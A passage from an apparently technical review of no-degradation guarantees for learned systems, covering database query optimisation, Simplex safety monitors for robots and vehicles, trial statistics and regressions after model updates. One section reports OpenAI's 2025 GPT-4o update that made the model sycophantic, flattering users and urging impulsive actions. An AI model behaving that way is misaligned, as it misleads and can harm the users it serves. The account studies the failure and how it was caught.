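3. A trial run outside production compares the job with and without the change. To save money, QO-Advisor tests one job of each recurring type and stops when its budget runs out.
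4. A validation model predicts the change in processing time, the total time that all machines spend on computing and on reading and writing data. The change goes live only if the predicted reduction is at least 10 per cent.

In trial runs of 950 jobs, estimated costs had no real correlation with latency, the time a job takes from start to finish. More than 40 per cent of the jobs with the largest estimated improvements became slower. The estimates still helped to rule out terrible plans. When the team ignored them and changed rules at random, some plans were slower by orders of magnitude, and trial runs that usually took half a day had not finished after three days.

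A single trial run was not enough either. When the team repeated its comparisons a week later, more than 40 per cent of jobs did worse with the change. The cause was random variation in a huge shared system. When the team ran jobs ten times with the default settings, latency varied by more than 5 per cent for over 90 per cent of them. The validation model therefore relies on the amounts of data a job reads and writes, which are steadier than its running time. The required 10 per cent reduction adds a safety margin. In a test on 150 jobs, 91 per cent of those that met this requirement used less processing time.

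Zhang and colleagues then compared the approved changes with the default settings on 70 jobs from one day, again outside production:

| Measure | All 70 jobs | Best job | Worst job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time | −14.3% | Almost −50% | +15% |
| Latency | −8.9% | −90% | About +45% |
| Containers (units of computing capacity) used | −52.8% | More than −60% | About +10% |

Latency rose in 14 of the 70 jobs, though some of these increases may have been due to chance. The largest increase was three times the largest increase in processing time, probably because the validation model checks only processing time. A company that cares about both measures needs a separate limit on each, like Spotify's guardrails.

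These results were good enough for Microsoft to enable QO-Advisor by default for this workload in November 2021. But Zhang and colleagues say that regressions in even 1 per cent of SCOPE jobs could produce more customer complaints than the product team could handle. They expected QO-Advisor to have a suggestion for about 5 per cent of the distinct jobs in a workload, so if a fifth of those became slower, that would be 1 per cent of the total. Most of the slowdowns were much smaller than 45 per cent, and not all would lead to complaints. Even so, the system did not meet the strict standard in the paper's introduction, and its designers describe their approach to catching regressions as "best effort".

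### Why databases keep the old optimiser

Regressions have also held back the automation of index selection. Indexes are data structures that help a database find records quickly. In *ML-Powered Index Tuning*, Siddiqui and Wu (2023) call the requirement to avoid significant regressions a major impediment to fully automating their selection. Tools that choose indexes rely on the optimiser's cost estimates, which can be wrong about actual running times.

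As of October 2025, companies were still hesitant about learned query optimisation. Tian (2025), writing from inside Microsoft in *Query Optimization in the Wild*, gives several reasons. Production systems are far more complex than research prototypes, engineers need to be able to explain and debug the choices, and training and running the models is expensive. A model trained on old queries may also cause regressions when the workload changes. Tian calls replacing the optimiser with a learned model a "heart transplant", and keeping the optimiser but adjusting its settings a "pacemaker". Companies have generally found the pacemaker approach more feasible, and QO-Advisor is one of Tian's examples of it.

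Some products also have a fallback for individual queries. Microsoft's SQL Server records how each query performed under past plans and can return to the last good plan if it detects a regression. Oracle's database keeps a set of accepted plans for each query and chooses among them. The SQL Server method doesn't have to predict which plan will be better, but at least one user has to experience the slow plan before SQL Server can correct it.

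Another approach is to test a plan before any user depends on it. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) describes a system that runs alternative plans offline and uses one only if it beats the default. This suits queries that recur often enough to justify the testing. The test results can go out of date as the data change, and one fast run on a system as variable as SCOPE is weak evidence that a plan is better.

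Recent benchmark results are mixed. *RELOAD* (2026) compares a new learned optimiser with several older ones, including Bao, the research system that inspired QO-Advisor. On PostgreSQL, an open-source database, the new optimiser cut regressions by a factor of up to 2.4 relative to Bao. But on the standard TPC-DS benchmark, the older learned methods did worse than PostgreSQL's own optimiser, and the new one only matched it. *LQRS* (2025) tests a method for Spark SQL, another data-processing system, that can revise a plan while the query is running. On four benchmarks, it produced no plans worse than the default. This is encouraging, but results on test queries do not bound the risk for a company's own workload.

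### What the operators asked for and what the theory offers

The managers of the cooling plants wanted a controller that obeyed fixed limits and matched the old one within weeks. Microsoft's database users wanted every job to perform predictably. The standard no-degradation guarantee covers neither request because it applies to average performance, not to fixed limits or individual jobs.

The proofs behind the guarantee also require far more data than a cooling plant produces in three weeks. A longer log from the old controller would not have helped much, because neither importance sampling nor SPIBB can justify deviating from a baseline that follows fixed rules.

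Control theory offers other kinds of guarantee. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees available for each family of methods. Some methods that learn a model of the system can guarantee that it stays stable or within its limits, if assumptions about the model's structure and errors hold. For reinforcement learning without such a model, the family closest to Luo and colleagues' controller, the paper lists "none intrinsic". Even the stronger guarantees would not ensure that a new controller uses no more energy than the old one.

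A live test can come closer to the standard guarantee if the operator chooses a tolerance and an error probability in advance. With the 10 per cent day-to-day variation assumed above and ten days for each controller, the standard error of the difference between them is 4.5 percentage points. For a new controller exactly as good as the old one to have an 80 per cent chance of passing a non-inferiority test, the operator would have to tolerate an 11 per cent rise in energy use. With 45 days for each controller, the required tolerance falls to about 5 per cent. The managers' deadline of a few weeks was therefore long enough to detect a very large rise in energy use, but too short to show that the new controller performed nearly as well as the old one.

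For databases, the difficulty is proving that each job is no slower. Suppose a job's running time varies with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the operator will accept a slowdown of at most 5 per cent. With the same error rate and power, the test needs

2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (10/5)² ≈ 50

runs under each plan, which would take about seven weeks if the job ran once a day in each version. The average is much easier to measure. One run of each of 70 jobs under both plans gives an average change with a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 14 points for a single job. Microsoft could therefore have certified an average improvement at reasonable cost, but its users had asked for predictable performance on every job.

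## How do robots and vehicles fall back on a proven controller?

A robot that loses its balance can hit the floor within a second, long before anyone could compare the learned controller's average performance with the old one's. Engineers therefore often keep a simple, proven controller running beside the learned one and let it take over while it can still prevent a fall or crash. To show that the learned controller also performs as well as the old one, the operator needs a monitor that measures performance, or many test runs.

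### A simple controller behind a complex one

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that it was originally meant for testing new controllers on critical systems and updating controllers while a system was running. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

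*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. The computer runs the fast program first, with a time limit, and checks that its output is in order. A verified routine lets the fast program move items but not change them. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. With a 1-second limit and a slow program that takes 10 seconds, the user gets a correct list within about 11 seconds, however bad the fast program is.

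A moving machine can't take back a bad command, so the monitor has to consider where a command will leave the machine. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all the safety limits, and recoverable if the proven controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h from two metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time. The complex controller may act only while the machine stays in recoverable states.

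Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, and its backup uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft in states from which the backup could stabilise it.

In this case the backup is a complete flight controller, but many backups do much less. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in an F-16, which then fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The paper explains that the backup in the automatic ground-collision avoidance system is a preset roll and pull. In a laboratory where model cars sometimes collided, Crenshaw (*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, 2008) used Simplex to stop cars whose locations were uncertain.

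A backup that only stops the machine can lower performance below the baseline even without an accident. Suppose the old controller completes 100 deliveries an hour and the learned one 110, but the monitor halts the robot 15 per cent of the time. The robot then completes 110 × 0.85 = 93.5 deliveries an hour. If the old controller took over during those halts, the robot would average about 108.5.

### One switch on a balancing pendulum

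Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system around a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The main controller is a small neural network trained in simulation. The backup is a linear formula that sets the motor voltage according to how far the rod and arm are from their target positions and how fast they are moving.

The monitor combines these four deviations, written as a vector x, into a single instability index:

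xᵀPx

P is a fixed table of weights, chosen so that the backup should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. The deviations are in effect squared, so halving all of them cuts the index to a quarter. A switch after a push works like this:

1. The monitor computes the index every 2 milliseconds. The network is in control and the index is close to 0.
2. Someone pushes the rod. The network reacts badly and the index rises, but the network stays in control while the index is below 1.
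3. When the index reaches 1, the monitor connects the motor to the backup.
4. The backup brings the rod towards the upright position. The network stays disconnected until the index falls below 0.1.
5. The network takes over again.

The gap between the two thresholds prevents the system from switching back and forth rapidly, which could itself make the pendulum unstable.

The region of recoverable states comes from a Lyapunov function. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a measure of distance or energy that never increases under the controller. If the index never increases under the backup, a state whose index starts below 1 stays below 1. Vernade and colleagues add that finding such a function takes skill and experience, which is one reason to keep the backup simple.

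The proof for the real pendulum has a gap because one very bad command could move the rod from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state, but Nesti and colleagues omitted this because computing time was limited. They argue that the true recoverable region is much larger than their estimate, and the problem never occurred in their tests. They also simulated states on the edge of the estimated region, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5 per cent, and the backup recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that such sampling does not provide an absolute guarantee.

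The protection also depends on the monitor and the backup continuing to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system crash that stops the backup removes the protection. Nesti and colleagues run the monitor and backup on an isolated part of the chip, under a separate operating system. Their monitor also switches to the backup if the network's output is late. Late output is a realistic danger because the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds, and the controller needs a new command every 4 milliseconds.

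None of this protects the network's performance. During training, the network lost reward for using a lot of voltage, but the monitor doesn't check voltage. A network that used twice as much voltage as the backup would stay in control as long as the rod stayed up. Similarly, the cooling plants' automatic handover didn't check for wasted energy. A monitor could also track average voltage, but it would detect the waste only afterwards, and it would need an estimate of what the backup would have used after the same pushes.

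### Switching too early or too late

A simple braking problem shows both risks. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and its backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs

2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot travels up to 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 1.2 metres. If it waits until 0.9 metres, the robot hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. If it switches at 3 metres, the robot never hits the wall, but the learned controller can never approach a loading dock at that speed.

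*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same margin in general terms. The designer shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one time step. A rough estimate of that movement, or of the region itself, makes the monitor switch to the proven controller earlier than necessary. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* reduces this problem by calculating in real time which states the system could reach. On an inverted pendulum, this more than doubled the region in which recovery could be verified.

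Another remedy is to have several backup controllers, since one may recover from a state that another cannot. The system in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) chooses among backups as conditions change, which gives the learned controller a larger region to operate in. It kept a mobile robot safe when faults were injected and when the robot's main controller was a network trained to imitate examples. Choosing a backup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

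If the system can check a backup controller's output, an operator can use a backup that performs well but is too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

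### Starting from a controller that works

Simplex lets an untested controller run and interrupts it when necessary. Engineers can also start with the settings of a working controller and change them gradually. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this with a statistical model that predicts how well each setting will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. It tries only settings that should, with high probability, perform above a chosen threshold. Among these, it looks for ones that might be the best or might show that more settings are safe.

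Suppose a drone's current controller has a gain (how strongly it corrects errors) of 1.0 and scores 100, with a measurement error of at most 1. The threshold is 95, and the engineers know that the score changes by at most 20 per unit of gain. The current true score is at least 99, so a gain of 1.2 must score at least 99 − 20 × 0.2 = 95, and the drone can try it. Each good result extends the range of gains that are safe to try. If the drone scores 104 at 1.2, the true score there is at least 103, and the range extends to 1.6.

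In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The initial controller flew safely but performed poorly, and SafeOpt improved its settings without human intervention. If the threshold is the baseline's performance minus a tolerance, SafeOpt gives a no-degradation guarantee for every setting it tries, which is stricter than a limit on the running total.

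The guarantee depends on performance changing smoothly as the settings change. If the drone suddenly begins to oscillate at a gain of 1.5, the limit of 20 points per unit is wrong and the calculation classifies a dangerous flight as safe. SafeOpt also can't reach a better group of settings if all the settings in between are unsafe. It works best with a few settings to tune, but even the pendulum's small network has 769.

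### Adding a learned correction

A network can improve on an existing controller by adding a correction to each command. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) shows how this can fail even though the old controller keeps working. The correction changes how the machine moves, which takes it into states absent from the training data, where the correction may be wrong.

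Lippi simulated a single joint, similar to one in a wearable robot, whose position x follows

next x = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + command + noise

The baseline was a standard controller that responds to the size of an error and its rate of change. During data collection, it moved the joint by only about 0.3 radians each way. At 0.3 radians, the 0.15x³ term is about 0.004, too small to learn from 150 noisy records. At 2 radians, it is 1.2, more than half the 1.05x term.

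Lippi then froze the trained network, added its correction to the baseline and asked for larger movements. The joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the average squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the baseline alone, so averaging only the stable runs would show a 40 per cent improvement despite the failures.

The movements became larger when the network was switched on, so the test can't show how many failures came from the network's effect on the joint and how many from movements the network hadn't been trained on. The joint is also far simpler than a real robot.

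When Lippi let the network keep learning, with a limit on the size of each update, the error fell to 0.004. But a version that learned too slowly had an average error of 0.71, and one that learned fast without the limit reached 19.3, both much worse than the baseline. A more cautious option is to limit the network's correction itself. If the baseline stays stable under any disturbance of up to 0.5 units, and outside disturbances reach at most 0.2, the network can safely add or subtract up to 0.3. The joint then stays stable, though its movements may still be less accurate than before.

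### Monitoring progress instead of danger

Many failures of learned robots aren't dangerous. A robot arm that opens the wrong drawer breaks no safety limit, so a monitor has to detect that the task is going wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, develops monitors that need no examples of failure. One checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, since erratic changes often precede a failure. Another uses a model that interprets images and text to assess whether the task is progressing. The thesis also traces failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them, so that engineers can remove bad examples before retraining.

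Detecting a failure helps only if something better can take over. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a planner that makes a short correction, then returns control to the policy. Five networks, trained on 200 recorded runs of each task, estimate how close the policy is to success. When their average estimate puts the policy too far from success, the planner generates many sequences of movements close to the one the policy proposed. A learned model of the robot and its surroundings predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the start of the sequence with the best predicted result.

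The policy was π0.5, a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on a standard set of ten simulated kitchen tasks, but in only 72.6 per cent when the researchers varied the starting positions of the arm and objects. The monitor and planner raised this to 81.5 per cent. On four of the tasks, Crosby and colleagues also compared their method with retraining the policy on its own successful runs:

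| Task | Policy alone | Retrained on successes | Monitor and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 66.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% |
| Open the top drawer and put a bowl inside | 57.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% |
| Put a bowl on the cabinet | 84.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Put a wine bottle on the rack | 53.0% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Mean | 65.2% | 78.2% | 80.9% |

The two methods have similar means but suit different tasks. The planner doesn't need access to the policy's internal parameters, which companies increasingly keep private.

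The planner isn't a proven controller, and it can cause a run to fail that would have succeeded. In 3,000 runs across all ten tasks, it prevented 369 failures and caused 102. When the task was to put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, it prevented 9 failures and caused 12, because its model wrongly predicted successful grasps and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. The method clearly improves the average success rate, but an operator who required no regression in any run would have to reject it.

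Crosby and colleagues tried a different fallback, adapted from a method designed to keep a robot in states from which success is still possible. It lowered mean success on the four tasks from 65.2 to 59.2 per cent. On the wine-rack task, it rescued 7 runs and ruined 80. Staying in such states and getting back to them require different skills, so a fallback needs its own test from the states in which it will take over.

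### A manoeuvre with no way back

A J-turn is a stunt in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Engineers study it as a last resort for avoiding collisions that braking can't prevent. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned J-turn controller with a reported success rate of 90.11 per cent, which its developers had measured on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

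Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials in varied conditions. To pass, the car had to turn 180 degrees (±10) and be settled when the controller handed it back, meaning that for the last half-second it was turning slowly and moving roughly in the direction it was pointing. Only 16.9 per cent of trials passed. Only 18.7 per cent completed the turn, so nearly all of the drop in the pass rate came from the new conditions.

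The 16.9 per cent figure doesn't predict success on the road. The trials also varied the reversing speed at which the controller starts to steer and the angle at which it begins to straighten the car. Six of the 12 combinations of these settings never worked, and the best passed 56.2 per cent of the time. A quarter of the trials started half a second after the simulator had placed the car, probably before the suspension had settled, and all of these failed. The simulator also produced sideways forces that no tyre could generate on asphalt. Two slower J-turns with a real car, in conditions that the simulation had marked as safe, both succeeded.

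The choice of measure mattered as much as the conditions. A looser score allowed an error of 25 degrees and included the time after the controller had finished. The best combination of settings by this score had 54.2 per cent success, but the controller never completed the turn with those settings. The car coasted the rest of the way. A monitor that used this score would approve the controller just as it was about to hand over a car that was still spinning to the next controller.

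Simplex is hard to apply in the middle of a J-turn. Even in the conditions the controller was developed for, the simulated car slid sideways by up to about five times the limit for staying stable without active control. A monitor that enforced this limit would forbid the manoeuvre, and switching between the manoeuvre's phases too early or too late can't be undone. The operator needs either a backup that can recover a spinning car or good evidence, before the turn starts, that the controller will finish it. The study doesn't compare the J-turn with ordinary emergency braking, so it can't show whether the controller is better than what drivers have now.

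### Why twenty trials are too few

Where no monitor measures performance, the operator has to compare the controllers in trials, and trials with real robots are slow. Suppose a new policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the old one in 16 of 20. The observed difference is 10 percentage points. By the usual normal approximation, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the true difference is

0.10 − 1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.10 − 0.184 = −0.084

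or about −8 percentage points. The new policy may therefore be worse than the old one, despite its higher score. The approximation is also rough with so few trials.

Showing that two equally good policies are nearly equal takes far more work. If both succeed 80 per cent of the time and the operator will tolerate a drop of 5 points, a non-inferiority test needs about 790 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. At three minutes a trial, that is 79 hours in total. With a tolerance of 10 points, about 200 trials of each would be enough.

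Even large simulated tests can leave small differences in doubt. Crosby and colleagues ran 1,200 trials of each method on their four tasks, and the planner succeeded in 80.9 per cent, against 78.2 per cent for retraining. If the two sets of trials are treated as independent, the lower bound on the planner's advantage is about zero. On a real arm opening a lunchbox, the planner raised success from 40 per cent in 120 trials to 60 per cent in 50. That difference was large enough that the lower bound on the gain is about 6 points, even with fewer trials.

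Running both policies from the same starting conditions makes the comparison more precise. Crosby and colleagues did this in simulation and also fixed the policy's random choices, so each pair of runs was identical until the planner intervened. Only the 471 pairs with different outcomes affected the estimated gain. The estimate's standard error was about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for separate trials, a reduction that would otherwise require more than twice as many trials. On a real robot, engineers can put the objects back in the same places, but small differences in grip or lighting remain.

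Even with pairing, 20 trials are too few to show that the new policy is better. At best, it succeeds in all 16 trials that the old one completed and in two more. If the policies were equally good, the two trials where they differ would still both favour the new one a quarter of the time. An engineer who wants to keep adding trials until the result is clear needs a sequential test, as a website does when it runs an A/B test.

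Proving by trials alone that a robot is safe is harder still. If a robot completes 20 runs without a fall, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing at the same confidence that it falls less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without a fall.

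## When does a guarantee fail to protect?

A no-degradation guarantee, like the results of even thousands of trials, holds only for the conditions, performance measure and comparison controller used. It can be mathematically correct while users end up worse off, because conditions have changed, the reward omits something they value, some of them lose while others gain, or the old controller used for comparison was poor. The protection also weakens when an operator relies on it for one update after another.

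### When the future differs from the log

Most proofs assume that the future will resemble the logged data. Suppose a new policy's lead over the baseline has fallen by one point a month for a year, from +6 in the first month to −5 in the last. Its average lead is +0.5, so with enough data it will pass a standard test, even though it will be 6 points behind next month if the trend continues. More data from the same twelve months would only narrow the confidence interval around that average.

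Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* that slow change can be more dangerous than fast change. They simulated a recommendation service whose users' interests vary with the seasons, and compared a standard test with their own method, SPIN. Both were designed to limit the chance of choosing a policy worse than the baseline to 5 per cent. The table shows how often each method chose a worse policy.

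| Speed of change | Standard test | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Fast change makes rewards fluctuate more, which widens the standard test's margins of error, so fewer new policies pass. When change is slow, the margins stay narrow and policies pass on outdated evidence.

SPIN forecasts performance instead of averaging it. It reweights each past run to estimate how the new policy would have performed at that time, fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. To measure the uncertainty, it repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve. It does the same for the baseline, whose future performance is also unknown, and switches only if the new policy's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. For the policy with the shrinking lead, SPIN would forecast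 a deficit and keep the baseline. In the simulation, its average gain was more than twice the standard test's whenever interests changed, though smaller when they did not.

The forecast assumes that performance changes smoothly, as it might when a cooling plant's sensors slowly lose accuracy, and that the policy's own actions don't cause the change. Damage to a robot violates the first assumption, and a recommendation service that alters its users' tastes violates the second. The confidence level also becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

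Changes that repeat are easier to handle. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates a policy's performance on a future date from logged days that share a feature with it, such as the day of the week or the season. For next Saturday, the method can reweight only the Saturdays in the log, then use a fitted model of rewards to adjust for other differences. Using about a seventh of the records makes the margin of error roughly √7, or 2.6, times as large. A narrower feature, such as being a Saturday in December, selects days that are more relevant, but fewer of them. The method can't account for a change that neither the shared feature nor the reward model captures, such as the arrival of a competitor. It also produces only an estimate, and a guarantee would still need a lower bound on performance.

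An operator can also allow for change without forecasting it. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write stock-control rules, tests each new rule by replaying past data and requires it to beat the baseline by a margin that covers the worst mismatch between the replay and live use. If the mismatch could shift the comparison by 3 points, the new rule has to win by at least 3 points in the replay. The guarantee then holds if the margin is large enough, but past data alone can't confirm that it is.

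New users can cause the same problem as a new season. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that stayed within the safety limits in training often violated them on new patients. Adding a run-time filter that used a learned model of the patient to block unsafe actions increased time in the target blood glucose range by 13 to 14 per cent for strong algorithms. The study used fixed limits rather than comparisons with a baseline, but a no-degradation guarantee computed from one group of patients would have the same weakness.

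### When the measure leaves something out

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT service, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward a model for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

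Before release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive response.

OpenAI doesn't describe a formal no-degradation guarantee, but the update would probably have satisfied one based on these measures. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same incomplete signals more precisely. Both the training and the A/B test used thumbs-up ratings, so they shared a flaw.

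The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Being able to restore the old version limited the harm that the tests had failed to prevent.

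OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. These should catch the same fault next time, but not faults that nobody has thought to measure. The company also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence against it was testers' judgement. This can catch faults that have no metric yet, but it will probably also stop some good updates, and nobody can attach an error probability to a tester's feeling that something is off.

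### Regressions behind a better average

A complete measure can still hide losses if it is an average, as with the cooling policy that improved the overall score but did badly on humid nights. The same happens with recent language models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human grades of how well a text answers a search query with those given by successive versions of several models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grade more often than version 3.1, by 7 and 3 percentage points on the two test collections. But of the judgements that the older version got right, the newer one got 5.7 per cent wrong.

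The effect of an update can also depend on how people use the model. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact matches on one collection fell from 56 to 36 per cent with one set of instructions and rose from 39 to 45 per cent with another. A supplier's certificate that a new version is no worse therefore gives little assurance to a customer who uses the model differently.

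Regressions can do more harm than a system's average performance suggests, because people learn where the system is reliable. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that even a switch from one wrong answer to another can matter, since users may have found ways to work around the old mistake. To reduce such changes, they train a small add-on for the new model. When the model being trained predicts the next piece of text correctly, they train it to match the updated model's predictions, and otherwise to match the old model's. This cut regressions by up to 40 per cent in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but most of them remained.

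Another approach is to predict which cases will regress and send them back to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in five updates within model families, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions, and found none that worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best sign for multiple-choice questions. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer often helped.

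Confidence was also much less useful when the operator didn't know which answers the old model had got right, as is usually the case in live use. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the probability that confidence ranked a regression as riskier than another case then fell from over 80 per cent to about 60 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that image classifiers can regress even on cases where they were confident.

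Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of requests to the old model. This repairs some regressions but also discards some of the new model's correct answers. If the old model alone is right on 12 of 100 such requests and the new one alone on 15, sending them all to the old model loses a net three correct answers. Of the three updates they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a small programming test, and they chose the warning sign after seeing the results.

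An operator that knows the groups in advance can require a separate guarantee for each. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for pre-trial decisions covers only average outcomes, so a policy that meets it could still be worse for some subgroups. Separate guarantees need much more data. In the earlier example of a purchase rate, a non-inferiority test needed 2.35 million users under each policy. Running the same test on a group that makes up 2 per cent of users would require about 118 million users under each policy.

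Limiting the gap between groups is different from guaranteeing no degradation. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the difference in return between any two groups to a set tolerance on every task. Suppose two groups have returns of 100 and 98 under the baseline. A policy that gives both 90 closes the gap but leaves both worse off. A policy that gives them 120 and 100 helps both but may exceed the permitted gap.

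*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Such an agent learns from tasks it failed, so a change may improve its results on those tasks and worsen them on others. Under the paper's rule, the estimated gain on failed tasks must exceed the largest loss allowed on the rest. If an agent fails 20 per cent of tasks and its average reward on the others may change by up to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, the largest possible loss in the overall average is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Gains on the failed tasks must therefore add more than 0.04 to the overall average, plus a margin for estimation error.

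This rule stops working as the agent gets better. An agent with an average reward of 0.97 can gain at most 0.03, but if it fails 3 per cent of tasks, the rule assumes it will lose the full amount allowed, 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485. Since this exceeds the largest possible gain, no improvement can pass, even one that does no damage. Cai and colleagues solve this by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst. Both approaches limit only the average loss over tasks, so a serious regression on one task can still pass.

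### Beating the wrong controller

A guarantee is only as useful as the baseline it refers to. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-examined three influential learned controllers for cloud computing. DeepRM allocates computing resources among jobs, Decima schedules jobs whose steps depend on one another, and a controller by Rossi and colleagues decides how many copies of a service to run and how much capacity each gets.

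The Rossi controller comes with a simulator that includes a simple rule for adding or removing capacity when use crosses a threshold. When Khilji and colleagues delayed the readings of both controllers by 10 seconds, the learned one beat the simple rule by 965 cost units. When they then replaced the rule with a copy of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud services, the lead fell to 23 units.

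The simple rule had performed terribly because it kept reacting to old readings, and the number of copies swung between the minimum and maximum. The Kubernetes-style controller stayed steady because it ignores differences of up to 10 per cent and waits five minutes before removing capacity. The table shows how much less the learned controller cost than each of them; a negative number means it cost more.

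| Condition | Against the simple rule | Against the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −86 | −32 |
| Readings delayed by 10 seconds | +965 | +23 |
| More very long requests | −106 | −52 |
| Deliberately altered readings | −91 | −37 |

With delayed readings, the learned controller would easily have passed a no-degradation test against the simple rule. But an operator who switched from the Kubernetes-style controller because of that result would have paid more in the other three conditions. Even with delayed readings, the learned controller's advantage over the Kubernetes-style controller disappeared when the latter was set to keep machines at least 60 per cent busy.

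The cost measure also gave changes in capacity a weight of only 1 per cent, which hid a difference that operators would care about. Under normal conditions, the learned controller made about 1,500 changes per test period, compared with 56 for the simple rule. Raising the weight to 30 per cent increased the simple rule's advantage from 99 to 487 units.

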